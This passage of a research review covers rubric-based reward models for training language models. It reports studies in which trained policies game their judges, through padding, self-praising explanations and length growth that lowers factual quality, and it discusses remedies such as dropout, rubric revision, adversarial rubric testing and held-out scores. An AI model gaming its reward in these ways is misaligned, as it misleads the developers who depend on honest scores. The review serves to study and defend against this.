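A judge that applies every criterion correctly can still train a policy to write worse answers if the rubric leaves out something important. To look for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model's medical answers with those of the model trained by the strong judge, this time without the rubric. These are the average ratings from 1 to 7:

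| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

For 432 prompts, the panel picked a clear winner both with and without the rubric. In 304 of those cases, it preferred the trained model's answer when it used the rubric and the original model's answer when it didn't. The same judges reached both verdicts, so weak judging can't explain the difference.

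The likely explanation is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the rubric weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

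The drop in factual correctness partly reflects this growth. The panel had instructions to count false claims, so an answer nearly three times as long with the same error rate would get a lower rating. For a given prompt, answers that met more inclusion criteria tended to contain more false claims (correlation 0.20), but the share of false claims hardly changed (correlation −0.01). The panel also had to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. A reader who wanted thorough coverage might disagree with the panel, and the study includes no human comparison of whole answers.

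On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell by only 0.24. The smaller fall may simply be due to length, since answers to these prompts grew by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8. The researchers suggest that smaller effects on these prompts are consistent with HealthBench's better-balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding problems. But those rubrics weren't used in the training or the rating, so they can't explain the smaller fall in this rating.

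The rubric gives little weight to internal contradictions. One sample criterion requires an answer to have "no medically incorrect statements or internal contradictions", and all criteria of this type make up 3.6% of the weight. If a report's rubric is weighted the same way, the policy can gain more by adding material than by checking that the sections agree. The added material also creates more opportunities for contradiction. In the story benchmark described earlier, contradictions rose roughly in proportion to length, so a report that became 2.8 times as long might contain almost three times as many.

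The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) argues that dividing a reward into criteria makes it harder to exploit, without any extra training objective. The results here count against that as a general rule. The survey also cites a proof that, for any fixed and finite list of criteria, there is a possible true reward that the list misses completely. No list can therefore be safe for every purpose, though the proof doesn't show that actual readers have such a reward in mind.

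### Padding and self-praise

A reward model that gives one overall score has no list of criteria, but a policy can exploit it in similar ways. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-32B in two ways, without first fine-tuning it on examples, and measured how much of its creative writing was padding.

In one version, GRPO used scores from a conventional reward model. In the other, Writing-Zero, a language model wrote a critique of two texts before scoring them. The training program compared each text with a randomly chosen one from the same group, as in the story experiment with screenwriters' preferences.

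"Explanation" in this table means unnecessary text in which the model justifies or praises its own answer. The paper doesn't give the unit of length:

| Training | Average length | Explanation | WritingBench | In-house test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional reward model | 1,872 | 417 | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Writing-Zero | 1,292 | 58 | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Fine-tuning on examples only | 1,251 | 125 | 8.56 | 3.31 |

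Explanations made up 22% of the text from the policy trained with the conventional reward model, compared with 4% for Writing-Zero. The rest of its text was also longer than Writing-Zero's. Jia and colleagues report that this policy's output became largely unreadable gibberish, yet it had the highest WritingBench score in the study. This is a reason to be cautious about the WritingBench gains reported in LongWriter-Zero, ACE-RL and SuperWriter, discussed in earlier sections, although they may have used different versions of the scorer.

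The conventional reward model predicted human preferences better than the pairwise model did, picking the preferred text 64.7% and 62.8% of the time on two sets of writing samples, compared with 57.5% and 54.8%. A scorer can evidently do well on ordinary texts and still fail on the unusual texts that a policy learns to produce when trained on its scores.

The two versions differed in the reward model and the training algorithm, so the experiment doesn't show which of these differences reduced the padding. The advantage was also smaller when training started from a fine-tuned model. In that case, human readers preferred the pairwise version in 28 comparisons and the conventional version in 18, with 120 ties. This difference could be due to chance.

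### Stronger judges and earlier stopping

The most obvious remedy is a better judge. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in the medical experiment and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But when GPT-5.4 alone graded without the rubric, the science answers won only 37.6% of comparisons against the original model's. A stronger judge applies the rubric more accurately but doesn't supply what the rubric leaves out, and it costs more to run on every rollout.

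Developers can also look for a judge's weaknesses before training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines which known tricks a policy exploits when it trains against a particular judge, so that developers can screen judges. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds known biases to a judge and studies how they lead to reward hacking. Tests for known weaknesses can miss ones that nobody has thought of.

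Another option is to stop training before the policy gets worse. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that doesn't need a panel. The policy writes ten answers to a prompt with the rubric in view, and the program measures how probable the same answers would be without it:

gap = average of [log p(answer | prompt) − log p(answer | prompt and rubric)]

Here p is the probability that the policy assigns to the answer, and the program averages the log probabilities over the answer's tokens. The gap is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, the kind of answer it would write with it. In all four main training runs, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's rubric score. The weak judge's own score was still at or near its highest value when training ended, so it gave no sign that the panel's score had peaked.

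This signal detects only failures where the scorer is fooled. If the rubric doesn't mention contradictions, the gap can close while the policy's reports contradict themselves more and more.

### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make shortcuts less reliable by leaving out a random share of each rubric's criteria at each training step. They calculate the reward from the remaining criteria, always keeping at least three. All rollouts for a prompt are scored on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. The method needs no extra judge calls.

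GPT-4o-mini provided the training reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, regularly graded the policy on separate benchmarks. These are Claude's scores for Qwen3-8B, along with the percentage of criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited and Claude rejected:

| Subject | Criteria dropped | Best score | Average score, steps 400–600 | Wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% |
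| | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9% |
| | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8% |
| | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak when no criteria were dropped and 16.4 points when half were. The peak scores were similar, so a developer who regularly checks with a stronger judge could gain more by stopping at the peak than by using dropout and continuing. In the medical experiment, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower late score than dropping none. The researchers ran each condition only once.

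Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some of them are near-duplicates. If three criteria reward the same behavior and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout groups similar criteria and drops each group as a unit, so all three are dropped together 50% of the time. It gave higher scores than ordinary dropout in both subjects and at all three model sizes.

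Dropout could make consistency harder to learn. Suppose two reports differ on only one criterion, whether their sections agree. With 50% dropout, the reward treats the reports as equal half the time. If they differed on four criteria, all four would be dropped only one time in 16. Yang and colleagues see this as an advantage because the model is slower to learn tricks that exploit a single criterion, but it would also be slower to learn an important requirement that has only one criterion. Developers could exempt consistency from dropout, though the experiments didn't test this.

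### Revising criteria during training

Fan and Yoon deal with vacuous credit by having the judge give three scores for each criterion, based on whether the text satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether there is evidence to support it. The credit is the lowest of the three. If the judge thinks Methods and Results agree but notices that Results gives no number, the low content score limits the credit. But the same judge gives all three scores, so one oversight can raise them all.

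The MetaRubric method also updates the rubric between stages of training. It increases the weight of criteria that the policy often fails and rewrites ambiguous ones. For instance, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". A revision takes effect only if it improves agreement with a reference panel and a separate review finds that the requirement hasn't changed.

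The researchers tested the method on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench, and on questions about dental X-rays. These are the scores for Qwen3-4B and its version that reads images. The fifth row comes from subtracting the published losses from MetaRubric's scores:

| Training | HealthBench-Hard | Dental X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.83 | 20.59 |
| GRPO with a fixed rubric | 10.56 | 23.18 |
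| Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO | 13.28 | 25.72 |
| MetaRubric | 13.02 | 26.35 |
| MetaRubric without rubric updates | 9.85 | 21.95 |
| Retraining with MetaRubric's final rubric | 9.04 | 21.78 |

MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO on both tests, but changing the training algorithm helped almost as much. Without the rubric updates, MetaRubric scored below ordinary GRPO, so the three-score rule isn't enough by itself. The full method's scores fell by 1.22 and 2.59 points without that rule and a related limit on unsupported claims.

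The last row is surprising because the final rubric should be the clearest. Fan and Yoon suggest that the updates work because they match the policy's mistakes at each stage. That is plausible, but each result comes from a single training run, so some of the differences may be noise.

MetaRubric's review must also preserve the original requirements, so it can't add a consistency criterion that the first rubric left out. A general quality score partly makes up for this. It is the lowest of the ratings for relevance, coherence and concision, and a poor score can cut the reward by up to half. Padding would therefore lower a report's reward, but a wrong number in a concise report might not.

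### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from Rubric Dropout, describes a way to find missing criteria before the policy can exploit them. A language model tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. If a second model confirms that the answer has a serious defect, a third revises the rubric to catch it. The revised rubric must give the bad answer a lower score and pass a review. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

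In a simple example, the first rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France. The attacker names Paris but places it in Asia, and the repair adds a check for this error. An attacker could also write a polished draft of the trial report that gives 412 participants in one section and 421 in another. If the rubric gave it full marks, the repair would probably add a check on the number enrolled.

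The researchers measured how often each type of rubric gave the better of two answers the higher score, across nine test sets:

| Method of writing rubrics | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written directly from the prompt | 70.11% |
| Defects described, but no bad answers written | 71.69% |
| Answers written, but without deliberate defects | 72.80% |
| Best competing method | 73.97% |
| RubricArmor | 77.09% |

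Writing actual bad answers and making them deliberately defective both seem necessary. The team also used the rubrics to train three small models on 2,000 chat requests. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including every one that corrected for length or style. This is only indirect evidence that RubricArmor reduces reward hacking, because the team compared the finished models instead of tracking a stronger judge's scores during training.

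The attacks can find only defects that the attacker produces and the quality judge recognizes. If the judge misses the conflict between 412 and 421, the rubric won't change. If it reports a conflict that doesn't exist, the new criterion may penalize correct reports. The policy may also learn other ways to exploit the rubric later in training, when the rubric can no longer be changed.

### Keeping one score out of training

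None of these remedies can show that a rubric covers everything that matters. To check that, developers need a score that the policy never trains on. Mahmoud and colleagues, for example, ran a comparison without a rubric and found a decline that even strong judges missed when they used the rubric.

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) evaluates the policy with two judges separate from the training judge, one of them from a different model family. They see the question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, but no rubric, and rate overall quality from 1 to 10. The paper claims that a policy couldn't raise these ratings by repeating what worked in training. This claim is too strong, because padding, for example, might appeal to the training judge and also to the separate judges, whose instructions mention correctness,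 completeness and relevance but not concision.

A separate score can use a rubric instead of a holistic judgment. *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation* (2026), on job searches, checks its policies with a different judge and a rubric that it keeps out of training. One policy had trained on an older rubric with no penalty for copying a user's profile word for word. The separate judge scored it −0.646. The training judge could also detect the problem once a newer rubric covered copying, and scored the policy −0.815.

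A single holistic score for a long report could easily miss two conflicting numbers several pages apart. A better check would also include a count of contradictions, from a detector that wasn't used in the reward, and human review of a sample of the reports. Developers can use the results to decide when to stop training or which criteria to add. If they add the check's score to the reward, the policy can learn to exploit that too, and they will need a new check.
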